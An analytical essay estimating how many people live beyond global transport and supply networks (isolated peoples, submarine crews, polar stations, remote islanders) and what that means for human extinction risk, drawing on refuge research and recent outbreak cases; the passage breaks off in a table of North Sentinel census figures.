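# How many people live beyond global transport and supply networks, and what the number implies for human extinction

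## Why people count those who are cut off, and who has tried

At any given time, a small part of humanity has no physical contact with the rest. Missile submarine crews on patrol see no outsiders for weeks or months, and the staff of some polar stations see none all winter. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, attack those who land there and have kept visitors away for far longer. If a lethal disease spread around the world this week, or a war stopped all shipping, the effects would reach these people late or not at all, and some of them already live without anything that ships bring. Since at least 2007, writers on existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects) have asked which people a worldwide catastrophe would miss and whether they could keep the species going. More recently, forecasters have raised the question in the debate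 about artificial intelligence, and some cite people in remote places as a reason to doubt that an AI could kill literally everyone.

### Extinction and collapse

The number of people cut off from global networks matters because extinction and collapse are different. Extinction means no humans are alive. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) defined social collapse as a fall in a society's productivity out of proportion to the disruption that caused it. Power, water, food and transport depend on one another, so a long failure in one can make the others fail, which may kill more people than the original disruption.

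A disaster can therefore ruin every industrial economy and kill billions without coming near extinction. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, calculates in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. He estimates that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. According to Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025), an extinction event would have to eliminate virtually everyone across all the environments that people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The proposed thresholds for a global catastrophe are far lower, with one set at ten million deaths and another at a tenth of the world's population. Whether a collapse would lead to extinction is a separate question, which Luisa Rodriguez examined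 in 2020.

A few thousand forest dwellers and sailors hardly matter to anyone worried about collapse, because they cannot keep a power grid running, but they may determine whether humanity goes extinct. How much weight to put on that depends on a moral view. Hanson observed that someone who cared only about the number of deaths would see little difference between a disaster that killed 99 percent of people and one that killed 99.9 percent. If one also counts the generations that would never exist, extinction is worse than either by much more than the extra deaths. The case for spending money on the last few survivors depends heavily on counting those generations.

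Survivors also have to be numerous enough to last. The minimum viable population is the smallest group likely to persist over generations without outside partners. Writers on this subject use figures from about 100 to several thousand people.

### A refuge for a hundred people

The figure of 100 comes from Hanson, who used it as a reference point and did not claim to have established it. Genetic studies had suggested that groups of about seventy people colonised Polynesia and the Americas. Hanson supposed that 100 survivors in a healthy enough environment could live by hunting and gathering, and that their descendants would return to present numbers and productivity within twenty thousand years. With fewer than 100, Hanson assumed, humanity would die out in a few generations. These figures applied only if the survivors were near one another. If they were scattered across the Earth and could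 not come together, it might take many thousands of them.

Hanson's reason for wanting to protect such a group was mathematical. The severity of wars, earthquakes and plagues seems to follow a power law, in which the chance of an event more severe than s is

P(S > s) = k·s^(−α)

with k a constant and α a number that differs between types of disaster. For deaths in war α is about 0.41, which is low enough that most of the expected deaths lie in the very largest wars. But no war has killed most of humanity, so Hanson had to guess how the law continues once the severity S approaches the total population T. Suppose first that everyone is about equally vulnerable. Then the number of deaths D is simply the smaller of S and T (Hanson's draft prints "max" here, evidently a slip), and any disaster with a severity above T kills everybody. Extending the record of war deaths in this way gives roughly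 a one in a thousand chance of extinction each year.

Now suppose that people differ a great deal in how hard they are to kill. Hanson modelled this with a softer rule:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

The number of survivors, T − D, is then T²/(S + T), which is close to T²/S for a very severe disaster. Making such a disaster ten times worse leaves about a tenth as many people alive, whereas the hard rule leaves none in either case. Under the softer rule, the yearly chance of an event that kills everyone falls below one in three million, and the yearly chance of one that leaves fewer than 100 people is about one in 500,000.

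The two calculations use the same record of wars and differ only in how much people are assumed to vary in their resistance. The first source of variation Hanson mentions is geographic distance, so a count of people who are cut off is, in effect, evidence about which assumption is nearer the truth. The probabilities deserve little trust, since they come from extending a curve far beyond its data, and Hanson called the analysis "very crude and initial".

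If the number of survivors could fall just above or just below the threshold, a small protected group might determine whether humanity survives. Hanson therefore proposed refuges, places designed to keep some people alive through a global catastrophe. He pictured well-stocked secret rooms deep in a mine, with some way to watch the surface and block the entrance. A hundred people cannot run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one, so he suggested filling the rooms with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers and their tools. They might rotate in from a protected region where they kept their skills in use.

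Jason Matheny took up the idea in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), which used the cost of preventing asteroid impacts as its worked example. He thought refuges on Earth might be more cost-effective than refuges in space, and cited Hanson for the claim that a permanent population of as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances of survival. Repopulating the Earth from so few would take thousands of years, which Matheny considered a small setback compared to extinction.

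Both authors looked for purpose-built refuges and did not count people who were already out of reach. Matheny knew of no refuge that was self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied. Later designers also focused on refuges. In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) listed the qualities a refuge should have and made "surface independence", complete isolation from the Earth's surface, the standard to aim for. They also said a refuge should be continuously occupied because nobody knows when the catastrophe will come, a requirement that bears on any count as well.

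### Refuges that already exist

In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), published in the same volume of *Futures*, Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that the world already has places that serve much of this purpose. He called them unintentional refuges. They include shelters that governments and companies built for narrower purposes, and people protected by distance or by their own choice to live apart.

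| What Beckstead listed | Figure | Unit | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss communal bunkers | 300,000 bunkers, with room for all 7.6 million residents and a million more | shelter places | secondary sources |
| Bunkers for continuity of government | at least nine countries | countries | published accounts; capacities largely secret |
| Radius Engineering's private shelters | 1,100 shelters, to which 10,000 people have access | shelters, and persons with access | a news item and the company's own estimate |
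| Vivos's private shelters | 6,000 planned, with one site complete | shelter places | the company |
| US nuclear submarines | 59, with crews typically over 100 | vessels | US Navy |
| "Largely uncontacted" peoples | over 100 | peoples | Survival International, an advocacy organisation |

These figures cannot be added together, and the largest describes capacity. The Swiss bunkers hold food for about four and a half months, but hardly anyone is inside on an ordinary day. Beckstead raised this problem for American government bunkers, where a missile warning might leave too little time to get in. A snapshot count, meaning the number of people who meet a definition on a given day, would include almost nobody from the first four rows.

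Fifty-nine submarines with crews of just over 100 would carry about 6,000 people if the whole fleet were at sea at once. Beckstead did not calculate this total, which leaves out the other navies. Beckstead also asked whether the crews had a suitable mix of men and women to repopulate. At the time, the US Navy was still preparing to put women on its attack submarines.

That leaves the isolated peoples, Indigenous groups that avoid or refuse regular contact with outsiders. Writers often call them "uncontacted", but Beckstead noted that the word is disputed, since outsiders have generally met these groups at least once. Survival International's figure is the number of peoples, not individuals. Live Science's *Who are the least-contacted people on Earth?* gives a more recent figure of at least 196 groups. Beckstead gave two reasons for thinking that they would survive where others did not. They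 know how to live without modern technology, and many of them are vulnerable to diseases that most people elsewhere can resist, which shows how little contact they have had. But a group without resistance to a disease is safe only as long as nobody carries it in.

Beckstead's list leaves out merchant seamen, polar staff and inhabitants of remote islands. The paper later names farmers, hunters and survivalists as likely survivors of a collapse, again without numbers. These gaps don't weaken the argument, because it does not depend on a total. Beckstead reasoned that building a refuge is a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will then be able to help civilization recover when others could not. For most proposed catastrophes, one of the last two conditions would not hold. Some, including runaway AI in Beckstead's view, would kill the people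 in the refuge too. Others would leave so many people alive elsewhere that the refuge would add little.

An engineered pandemic was the hardest case. Somebody intent on killing everyone might spray isolated peoples from the air, or design a pathogen that animals would carry to them, but Beckstead thought this would take a special effort. Overall, it seemed to Beckstead very hard for any catastrophe that refuges could mitigate to kill all these peoples at once. This answers Hanson's proposal to put hunter-gatherers in a mine, since hunter-gatherers already live in the forest. Beckstead allowed that the isolated peoples might never rebuild an industrial society, and that a collapse combined with a global food crisis could be too much for them.

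Alexey Turchin, of the Science for Life Extension Foundation, and Brian Patrick Green, of Santa Clara University, were more hopeful about refuges and examined particular kinds more closely. In their 2017 paper, *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, they used military and nuclear-industry reference pages to estimate that there were 130 to 150 active nuclear-powered submarines worldwide, about half of them American. Navies keep patrols secret, so they could only guess that 35 to 70 were at sea at any moment. Yet their table of options lists, under current practice, 10 boats at sea with about 1,000 people aboard. At the same 100 people per boat, the guess in the text implies 3,500 to 7,000 people. The table may cover only the large missile submarines, but Turchin and Green do not explain the difference.

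That figure of 1,000 is still the closest thing in these works to a count of people out of reach on an ordinary day. Turchin and Green deliberately left out ships at sea, Antarctic bases, remote islands and private bunkers because none of them is independent of the surface. The submarines' longest known time under water is about three months, and Turchin and Green thought it safe to put the chance that such vessels would secure human survival at only 1 to 10 percent, depending on the event. They conceded that more people would survive on land in the most plausible catastrophes.

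*Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, a companion survey by Turchin and Green, starts with the roughly one million islands on Earth and selects fifteen that might serve. The criteria include distance from large settlements, fertile land, high ground against tsunamis and, ideally, 100 to 1,000 inhabitants. The selected islands vary widely. Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean with no airport, has 45 people at a scientific station. Pitcairn in the Pacific has around 50, and North Sentinel probably fewer than 100. Four of the fifteen have no permanent inhabitants. The list also includes Guam, New Zealand and Japan, although Turchin and Green describe Japan as "not remote".

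The populations in Turchin and Green's table add up to about 131 million people, 96 percent of them Japanese. The three tiny and remote communities together have fewer than 200. Turchin and Green chose islands for their promise as refuges, regardless of whether anyone lives there or how many aircraft land, so neither total measures how many people are cut off. Their paper ends with other island-like places, including taiga villages, desert oases, large ships, Antarctic stations and uncontacted tribes, but gives no numbers for them. Researchers at the University of Otago and Adapt Research ranked 20 whole island nations, with New Zealand second. They were looking for countries from which a technological society could be rebuilt, so their ranking is mainly about recovery from collapse, for which a country of millions is the right unit.

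### From a list to an argument about risk

Evan Murphy used Beckstead's list to argue that an engineered pandemic could kill billions without causing extinction, in a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum titled *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated*. Murphy thought such a pandemic was extremely unlikely "not to spare at least a few hundred or thousand people" among those with access to bunkers, on submarines or in isolated peoples. Murphy also thought the survivors could probably repopulate the Earth over many generations. If so, people who care most about the long-term future should worry less about biological risks and more about risks that would spare no one, such as a malevolent superintelligent AI.

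The "few hundred or thousand" is a guess at how many people would be left, and Murphy did not get it by adding up the groups on the list. Murphy gives no figures for bunkers or submarines, and the only group with a number is uncontacted peoples, put at 100 to 200 with a reference to Beckstead, whose paper has "over 100". Murphy also leaves out the groups missing from Beckstead's list, which makes the guess conservative in one respect, since seafarers and remote islanders would add to it.

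It is too generous in another respect, because Murphy's survivors would be in dozens of separate places and Hanson's figure of 100 holds only for people close together. A submarine crew, a bunker in Indiana and a group in the Amazon might add up to several hundred people without forming a viable population anywhere. The isolated peoples have the best prospects, since they at least have families and can feed themselves where they are. Neither Murphy nor Beckstead supplied the head count needed to tell whether any one of these peoples is large enough.

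A commenter on the post, a master's student in biomedical engineering, raised a different objection. The commenter argued that a pandemic this severe would almost certainly be a deliberate attack, and that the attacker could foresee who would be left, prepare a shelter, and plan to hunt down the survivors, which the commenter called "finishing the job". This is pursuit, a deliberate effort to find and kill people whom an initial attack missed. If pursuit is likely, counting the people the disease doesn't reach is only the first step in estimating who survives. The commenter also found this somewhat reassuring, because each further stage of an attack is another chance to stop it.

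None of these writers adds the groups into a total number of people, and no worldwide total has turned up elsewhere, though one may exist. Hanson and Matheny had little need for a total because they wanted to supply the hundred people themselves, and Beckstead needed only the judgement that a catastrophe would miss somebody. An estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction depends more on the number, and the available figures are far apart. Murphy's list suggested hundreds or thousands of survivors, while participants in a later forecasting tournament wrote of millions of people living very remotely. Much of the difference comes from what each writer counts as out of reach, since a village with no road and a submarine under the ice can both be called remote.

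## Cut off from travel, independent of supply: what the definition must settle

A useful definition needs two tests, one for how many days a group goes without visitors and one for how many days it can survive without outside supplies. A village in the New Guinea highlands may have no road and still receive visitors every week, but it grows nearly all its own food. A missile submarine receives no visitors for two or three months, but its crew would run out of food soon after that. A new disease would probably reach the village first, while a collapse of farming and shipping would starve the submarine's crew and might barely affect the village.

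A group is cut off from travel if no person or object from outside has reached it for T days. It is independent of supply if it can feed, warm and shelter itself for S days with no imports. T covers the days before the count and can often be found from a harbour log or flight schedule. S covers the days after the count, so it has to be estimated from the group's stores and harvests unless the group has already lived through a long interruption.

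### How long since the last visitor

The right value of T depends on the threat. Suppose a lethal disease spreads for L days before anyone notices it, and all travel stops on the day somebody does. A group is sure to escape only if its last contact came before the disease began to spread, more than L days before travel stopped, so T must be at least L. If governments need another two weeks to stop ships and aircraft, T must be at least L plus fourteen.

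The same reasoning gives the size of the count. Let nᵢ be the number of people in group i and Aᵢ the group's time since last contact on a randomly chosen day. The expected number of people whom the disease has had no chance to reach is

N(L) = Σ nᵢ · P(Aᵢ > L)

Each probability can only fall as L rises, so a longer silent period always means a smaller count, or at best an equal one.

How quickly a group drops out depends on how often people visit it. Tristan da Cunha, a British island in the South Atlantic, lies about 2,400 km from the nearest inhabited land and has no airstrip. Ships leave Cape Town for the island roughly ten times a year, according to Malay Mail (2026). If they arrived at even intervals of 36.5 days, the chance that the island had gone more than L days without a visit would be 1 − L/36.5. That is 62 percent for a disease that spreads unnoticed for 14 days, 18 percent for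 30 days, and zero beyond 36.5. If ships came at random with the same average gap, some gaps would be longer, and the chance would be e^(−L/36.5), or about 44 percent at 30 days and 19 percent at 60.

Both calculations overstate the island's isolation because they leave out tourists. *Tristan da Cunha Visitors' Feedback*, a page Peter Millington set up on the island's website in 2019, links to news of visits by four cruise ships and two yachts in March and April 2026. Kelly Green's *SA Agulhas II visitors' activities 2026* (2026) describes the South African ship's October visit as a short one of a few weeks. With visitors ashore for weeks, the time since last contact stays at or near zero.

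Tristan would have failed the travel test in April 2026 at any value of T that mattered. The cruise ship MV Hondius left Ushuaia, Argentina, on 1 April. It called at Antarctica, South Georgia, Tristan, Saint Helena and Ascension, among other places, according to the Australian Centre for Disease Control's *Hantavirus infection reported on cruise ship in the Atlantic* (2026). Some people aboard had Andes virus, a hantavirus that in rare cases passes from person to person. The United Kingdom notified the World Health Organization (WHO) on 2 May, so L was 31 days, counting from the ship's departure. The WHO (2026) reported that a man went ashore at Tristan on 14 April and fell ill on the 28th. The island's last contact was therefore at most 18 days old on the day of the alarm, but it needed to be more than 31 days old.

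The Australian agency knew of no evidence that people without symptoms pass on the virus. In a July update, WHO (2026) credited early detection and isolation of the case with preventing further transmission. Tristan was lucky, because a virus that spreads before symptoms appear could have circulated for two weeks in its single settlement of 216 people.

Setting T equal to L is cautious. Few travellers carry the disease in the first days of an epidemic, so a ship that calls then will probably not bring it, and the true number of people spared will be somewhat higher than N(L). A long voyage also helps, because an illness with a short incubation period causes symptoms before the ship arrives.

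Migratory birds land on most remote islands, and Turchin and Green listed the infections they carry among the main weaknesses of islands as refuges. The Maritime Executive reported in *Icebreaker to Extract Macquarie Island Researchers Due to Bird Flu Fear* that the Australian Antarctic Division was preparing to take all the staff off Macquarie Island, a research station in the Southern Ocean. A year without human visitors offers no protection against a disease that birds carry. Exposure to smoke or fallout depends on the wind, not on time since last contact. If the word "object" is read strictly, a plastic bottle on the beach would end a group's isolation, though it is hard to see what disease it would bring. For T to be useful, only arrivals that could carry the threat should reset the clock.

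Contact can also be indirect. A forest group may never meet a town dweller and still trade with a village that does, and a disease can travel down that chain. How long a group has been cut off therefore depends on where one draws its boundary. Hardly any hamlet goes a week without contact with its neighbours, but a whole valley may go months without contact with anyone outside it. The valley is the better unit when the threat is disease, provided that the count then assumes that its people survive or die together.

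### How long without imports

S has to cover the whole disruption, and disruptions vary in length far more than silent periods do. In a pandemic that kills nearly everyone, the people who escaped need to stay away only until no carriers remain. They could then live for a while on what the dead had left. Beckstead listed grain stockpiles, livestock and the food in shops and homes among the reserves that would remain in a global food crisis, and these would also remain after an epidemic. An S of a few months might then be enough, unless the disease persisted in animals.

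The cobalt bomb is a useful example of the other extreme. This hypothetical weapon would spread radioactive cobalt-60 over the whole Earth, though Beckstead thought it highly unlikely that anyone would build one that worked. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.26 years, so its radiation would take ten half-lives, or about 53 years, to fall a thousandfold, but government and private shelters generally hold no more than about a year of food.

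Whether a group lives on stores or on what it produces divides the count more sharply than any particular value of S. Crews and polar stations have stores that last for weeks or months, perhaps a year or two with rationing. Farmers, fishers and hunters have no such limit. Raising S from one month to three years excludes nearly every ship, submarine and station but keeps most subsistence farmers. Raising it from three years to thirty changes the count much less.

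*No Place to Hide?*, a review of 152 documents on resilience to global catastrophes by Jehn and colleagues (2026), supports counting subsistence farmers as independent of supply networks. It found that regions using few agricultural inputs, such as bought fertiliser, should keep up their food production even if infrastructure collapses. It also noted that smallholders already produce less food, which leaves them little to spare in a bad year.

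Communities can also lose their independence without noticing. Turchin and Green warned that far northern peoples who come to depend on rifles and motor boats may lose the skills that let their grandparents live without them. Such a community might manage only until its cartridges and spare parts ran out, so its S might be just two years. An observer who sees people living by hunting cannot tell from that alone whether they could do it without ammunition.

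Land that could feed people may not have residents who feed themselves. Turchin and Green's table of islands rightly puts remoteness and self-sustainability in separate columns. Spitsbergen and Japan are easy to reach, yet both get a "yes" for self-sustaining. So does Kerguelen, because it has sheep, edible plants and fresh water and could support a population for a long time. But a count also depends on whether the staff of Kerguelen's scientific station could live off the sheep through several winters, which the table doesn't address.

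A group can also pass the supply test for any S and still starve if its harvest fails. A village that imports nothing still needs sunlight, and Beckstead noted that dust from an asteroid impact or a nuclear war could block enough of it to disrupt food production worldwide.

### Who knows where they are

The hantavirus outbreak also shows that neither test covers whether outsiders know where the group is and can get there. An ordinary traveller may wait weeks for a ship to Tristan, but Britain was able to parachute a military medical team onto the island without waiting for one, according to The Maritime Executive's *Hantavirus Emergency Prompts First UK Long Range Paradrop of Medical Team* (2026). The patrol ship HMS Medway then took 18 days to sail from the Falkland Islands to Tristan and back, and it brought the parachutists home, according to MercoPress' *Falklands, HMS Medway delivered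 medical support to Tristan da Cunha* (2026).

This hardly matters for a natural disease, since a virus does not look for people, but it does matter when somebody might come on purpose, whether to help, to steal food or to kill. A group can pass the travel test for decades only because everyone has decided to leave it alone, and that decision can change in a day. A submarine is better protected because navies build it to hide. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Eli Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies that people expect to expose submarines and concluded that only one, the use of AI to process passive sonar signals, can improve detection. Sanchez expects the gains to be gradual and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

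Radio and internet contact should be recorded separately. A message cannot carry a germ, so a polar crew with a satellite link is still cut off from travel. The link lets the crew hear of an epidemic and refuse the next aircraft. People without a radio get no such warning and will be safe only if they habitually turn strangers away. In a plague the link is almost entirely a benefit, but against a hostile actor it may be a weakness, because a transmitter can reveal a group's position and whoever controls the link can mislead the people at the other end.

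### Six hard cases

The table applies these distinctions to six groups. The values are approximate, and the upper limits for crews apply only at the end of a voyage or a winter.

| Group | Cut off from travel? | Independent of supply? | Can outsiders find and reach it? | Radio or internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Sentinel Island | Yes, for months and probably years, because the islanders attack people who land | Yes, with no obvious limit, since they live by hunting, fishing and gathering | Yes, easily; outsiders stay away by choice | None |
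| Tristan da Cunha | For days or weeks, depending on the season | Largely, through farming and fishing, though fuel, medicine and machinery come by ship | Yes, within days | Yes |
| South Pole winter crew | Yes, for up to about eight months by the end of winter, apart from rare medical flights | No; the crew lives on food and fuel that arrived in summer | Everyone knows where it is, but cold and darkness make landing dangerous | Yes |
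| Missile submarine on patrol | Yes, for up to about three months by the end of a patrol | No; three to four months | No; hiding is its purpose | It listens and seldom transmits |
| Subsistence farmers in highland New Guinea | No; people walk to markets and visit relatives, and small aircraft land in many places | Yes for food, firewood and housing; steel tools and medicine come from outside | Yes, though often slowly and on foot | Varies from valley to valley |
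| Container ship in mid-ocean | For up to two or three weeks on a long crossing | No; food for some weeks | Yes; it broadcasts its position | Yes |

Only the people of North Sentinel pass both tests when T and S are large. Even so, the travel test is a poor measure of their safety from deliberate attack, because every navy has their island on its charts. Turchin and Green noted that the islanders came through the 2004 tsunami apparently unaffected, and thought they might carry on unchanged if the rest of humanity disappeared.

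The submarine is close to the opposite case. Turchin and Green estimate that it can stay independent of the surface for three to four months, and that an Ohio-class boat, the largest type in the American fleet, can do so for perhaps three to six months. Its reactor can run for 15 to 20 years, so it will have power and drinking water long after the food runs out. They calculated that such a boat could hold enough supplies for five years, but a count of today's crews has to use the food that navies actually load.

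How cut off it is from travel also depends on when one looks. If patrols last 90 days and departures are spread evenly, a third of the boats at sea have been out for more than 60 days. None has been out for more than 90, so a disease that spread silently for three months could have infected every crew before departure. At the South Pole in September, the crew has seen nobody from outside since about February, but in January aircraft come and go all the time.

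Travel reaches the highland farmers almost everywhere, but there is historical evidence that they could live without outside supplies. People farmed the large valleys for thousands of years before the first outsiders arrived in the 1930s. Their descendants now have steel axes and clinics, and losing those would cause deaths, but people could still grow sweet potatoes. Farmers like these make up most of the people who could live through an end to world trade, but very few of those a silent epidemic would miss.

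The container ship meets few of the criteria. Its crew has been away from port for a week or two, which protects them only against a disease that somebody notices quickly. They then have to land somewhere, and may be carrying the infection when they do. Turchin and Green pointed out that thousands of ships are at sea at any time and that some might wander for months after a catastrophe with infected people aboard. A mid-ocean crew counted as potential survivors can therefore also infect an island whose people would otherwise be counted.

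### Criteria for places built to survive

People who design refuges have faced the same choices. In 2015, Baum and colleagues listed qualities for a refuge, most of which correspond to something above. Isolation, which keeps the catastrophe out, matches the travel test, and self-sufficiency matches the supply test. Secrecy protects the refuge from desperate or hostile outsiders afterwards, and monitoring lets the people inside decide when to come out. The list also includes a founder population large enough to repopulate the world, and resources such as seeds, tools and libraries.

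Their standard of surface independence is stricter than either test, and it avoids the weakness about harvests because a refuge underground, under water or in space does not depend on sunlight reaching fields. Baum and colleagues acknowledged that stored food takes up much of the space, and that growing food by photosynthesis would help to freshen the air but could make the refuge less independent of the surface. They therefore suggested making food by chemical synthesis, which needs less energy, though people may not enjoy eating it. Of the six groups in the table, only the submarine's crew meets this standard, and only for a few months.

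Surface independence is too strict a rule for counting people. It would exclude the people of North Sentinel and Tristan and every farmer on Earth, all of whom would outlast the submarine's crew in a disaster that left the land usable. Some of the other criteria are also better suited to designing a refuge than to counting people. Baum and colleagues wanted a refuge to be accessible, so that people could get in when they needed to, which conflicts with isolation. North Sentinel's value as an unintended refuge depends on nobody trying to get in.

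### What COVID-19 does to definitions based on distance

The COVID-19 pandemic seems to pose a problem for any count of remote people. Baum and Adams (2022), in *Pandemic Refuges*, found that China and Western Australia kept the virus at a very low level for most of two years. On 18 January 2022 China had about 9 official cases per 100,000 people, against 19,553 in the United States. Western Australia had 49, while Victoria and New South Wales each had more than 7,000. Baum and Adams noted doubts about the Chinese figures. The modelled estimates they included put China at 1,358 cases per 100,000, about 150 times the official rate but still far below the 98,556 for the United States.

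Neither place was isolated before the pandemic. China is the most populous country in their tables, borders 14 others by land, and was where the outbreak started. It used mass testing, lockdowns and quarantine for arrivals. After two people crossed from Myanmar and reintroduced the virus, officials tested more than 280,000 residents. Western Australia closed its state border in April 2020 and kept it closed for 697 days, according to *Mobility data shows effectiveness of control strategies for COVID-19*. Perth is among the most remote large cities in the world, so distance surely helped there. Yet both places kept trading, and mining accounts for most of Western Australia's exports and 47 percent of its output. Baum and Adams call such a place an "open" refuge, which permits some interaction with the outside, as opposed to a "closed" refuge, which permits none.

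On a strict reading, then, well over a billion people stayed fairly safe for two years without being cut off from travel. Jehn and colleagues' review supports this. Islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people during the pandemic, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. Jurisdictions that set out to exclude or eliminate the virus had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than expected in 2020 and 2021, while the rest had 166.5 more. Many islands also chose exclusion, so the two comparisons overlap, but policy seems to have mattered at least as much as being an island.

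This undermines definitions that rest on distance, such as kilometres from the nearest city or the lack of an airport. Distance is a poor stand-in for the time since anyone arrived. Tristan is about as far from other people as a settlement can be, yet six vessels called there in the spring of 2026, and it had a hantavirus case.

The definition should keep the travel test, because it concerns people who are safe before anyone raises the alarm. A border closure starts on day L at the earliest, and whatever crossed before then is already inside. China could tolerate this because COVID-19 killed a small share of those it infected (Baum and Adams give 1.9 percent of known cases) and because tests could find infected people. Had the virus killed most of those it infected and caused no symptoms for a month, the testing staff would have fallen ill too. Baum and Adams think that a deadlier disease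 would give people more reason to keep a refuge closed, but that it could also disable those who run it.

Being able to close after a warning is therefore a separate property, which mostly belongs to states with working governments. It could protect far more people than all the islands, ships and forest groups together if a threat is detected within days, but it offers little protection against one that spreads undetected for two months. Counting these states' populations with the people who are already out of reach would make the total enormous and dependent on a guess about how early the warning comes.

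Even with warning, closing borders does not always keep a pathogen out. The Omicron variant, which spread much faster than earlier variants, reached Western Australia in December 2021, and infections were rising before the state reopened in March 2022. By April, Hong Kong had suffered a deadly surge, and Shanghai was under a lockdown so strict that food ran short. Baum and Adams concluded that refuges may not be viable against a pathogen that infectious, except perhaps those with no outside contact.

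## Counting settled groups: isolated peoples, remote islanders and subsistence communities

Some people live out of reach all year round, even without border closures. Isolated peoples probably number between five and twenty thousand. Some tens of thousands more people live on remote islands and in Arctic towns, though most of them see a ship or an aircraft every few weeks. Subsistence farmers number more than a billion, but very few of them go a month without outside contact. The count of isolated peoples is uncertain because hardly anyone has met them, while island censuses are usually right to within a few dozen people. The figure for farmers depends on how subsistence is defined.

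### Isolated peoples: groups and records

Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 isolated groups. It draws on government registers, allied organisations, and interviews with neighbouring Indigenous communities and anthropologists. It includes a little-known group only if the evidence is strong, such as well-tested direct accounts from two sources or signs verified by a government. PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025), an Associated Press story, called the result "one of the broadest tallies yet".

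Brazil has 124 of these groups, Peru 28, Colombia 18 and Bolivia 13. The other six places on the list, which treats West Papua separately from Indonesia, have between one and four each. These figures add up to 199 rather than the stated total of 196, presumably because the total counts peoples who cross a border only once. Brazil counts every group separately, even when several probably belong to the same people. Elsewhere, Survival International counts neighbouring groups as one people if they seem to belong together. Isolated Yanomami, who live on both sides of the border between Brazil and Venezuela, are therefore eight entries in Brazil and one in Venezuela, where there may be five groups. The Mashco Piro of Peru are also one entry, although they live in separate bands across an area nearly half the size of Costa Rica. A consistent count of groups would come to more than 196.

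Less certain reports from Suriname, French Guiana, Malaysia, Thailand and Papua New Guinea would bring the number to as many as 225. In 2000, Survival International estimated "at least 70". The count has risen because governments and neighbouring peoples now watch the forests more closely and because loggers and miners have driven some groups into the open, not because the isolated population has nearly tripled.

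Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, keeps the most developed official register of isolated groups, with 114 records, 29 of them confirmed (Brasil 247, 2026). Agência Brasil (2025) reported 28 confirmed groups and a separate count of 119 groups by a Catholic missionary council. Survival International's world total would drop to about 100 if it counted only the 29 confirmed groups in Brazil.

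Confirming an isolated group usually takes an expedition, and there have been few. In a story that seems to date from early 2022, the Brazilian news site Brasil de Fato reported a complaint by the Indigenous federation Coiab and the observatory Opi that FUNAI's teams had confirmed only five of more than 80 records under investigation since 2010. At that rate, FUNAI would need about two centuries to settle the 85 records still open. Even a successful expedition may not change the register. Brasil de Fato also reported that a FUNAI team had confirmed a new group in the south of Amazonas state, but the agency's leadership still had not recognised it months later.

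Politics can push the count up or down. In the Ituna Itatá territory, a FUNAI team found an old garden near water and a vessel for storing water. The archaeologist Camila Jácome told Brasil de Fato that isolated groups tend to return to such spots, and that the traces together pointed to an isolated people. After the team filed its report, FUNAI moved one of the authors to its human resources department, which he described as retaliation. Survival International accuses Bolsonaro government officials of suppressing the evidence there so that ranchers could have the land. But Survival International is a campaigning organisation with an interest in a high count. It also keeps many locations secret, with good reason, so outsiders cannot check all its entries.

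### From groups to people

The number of groups is a poor guide to the number of people because the groups differ so much in size. The Mashco Piro number around 750 (Heath 2026, *Peruvian government blocks proposal to protect uncontacted Indigenous people’s territory*), and about 500 Hongana Manyawa live in isolation on the Indonesian island of Halmahera. The Akuntsu of Brazil had only seven members left when outsiders made contact in 1995, after ranchers' gunmen had killed the rest, and three are still alive.

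If the Mashco Piro, the Hongana Manyawa and the people of North Sentinel together number about 1,350, and the other 193 entries average between 20 and 100 people, the total is roughly 5,000 to 21,000. This estimate depends mostly on the assumed average, which nobody has measured. The lower half of the range seems more likely because many of the Brazilian entries are single bands. Live Science wrote only of "thousands of people".

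A published summary of *Brazil and Peru are failing uncontacted people*, an article by Cusurichi Palacios and Marubo, gives a much higher figure, equating half of the 196 groups with "tens of thousands of people". Even 20,000 people in 98 groups would mean an average of more than 200 per group. That is hard to reconcile with a list on which the two largest peoples have 750 and 500 members and some groups have only a few survivors.

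When nobody can approach a group, observers count what they can see from the air or find on the ground. They estimate a camp's population by multiplying the number of dwellings in use by the number of people in each. If a flight photographs ten family huts and each houses four to six people, the camp has 40 to 60 inhabitants. If half the huts are empty, it has 20 to 30. If there is a second camp hidden under the trees, the whole group may be twice as large as the first estimate. Observers can make a similar estimate from gardens, using the cleared area and the crops a person needs.

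Both methods can count the same people twice. The Mashco Piro build temporary huts on river banks in the dry season to fish and collect turtle eggs, then leave the huts behind. Salomon Dunu, a Matsés man from Peru who remembers life before contact, told Survival International that his people would abandon their gardens and make new ones elsewhere. A small group that moves often can therefore leave as many traces as a large settled one. Other groups leave hardly any traces. The anthropologist Beatriz Huertas told Live Science that the Kakataibo of central Peru cover their footprints with earth. Live Science also reported that officials did not notice one Brazilian group until 2021.

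### North Sentinel: a century of guesses

The North Sentinel islanders should be easy to count, since they are one people on one island of about 60 square kilometres. The Indian government has tried to include them in its census, although Live Science wrote that it had not. Indian Tribal Heritage's *Census 2011* reproduces an official account of the attempts.

| Census | Figure | How officials arrived at it |
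|---|---|---|
| 1901 to 1921 | 117 | Estimate |
| 1931 | 50 | Estimate, which officials used again in 1961 |
| 1991 | 23 | Head count |
| 2001 | 31 and 39 | Head counts by two parties on 23 and 24 February |
| 2011 | 15 | Observation from a distance |

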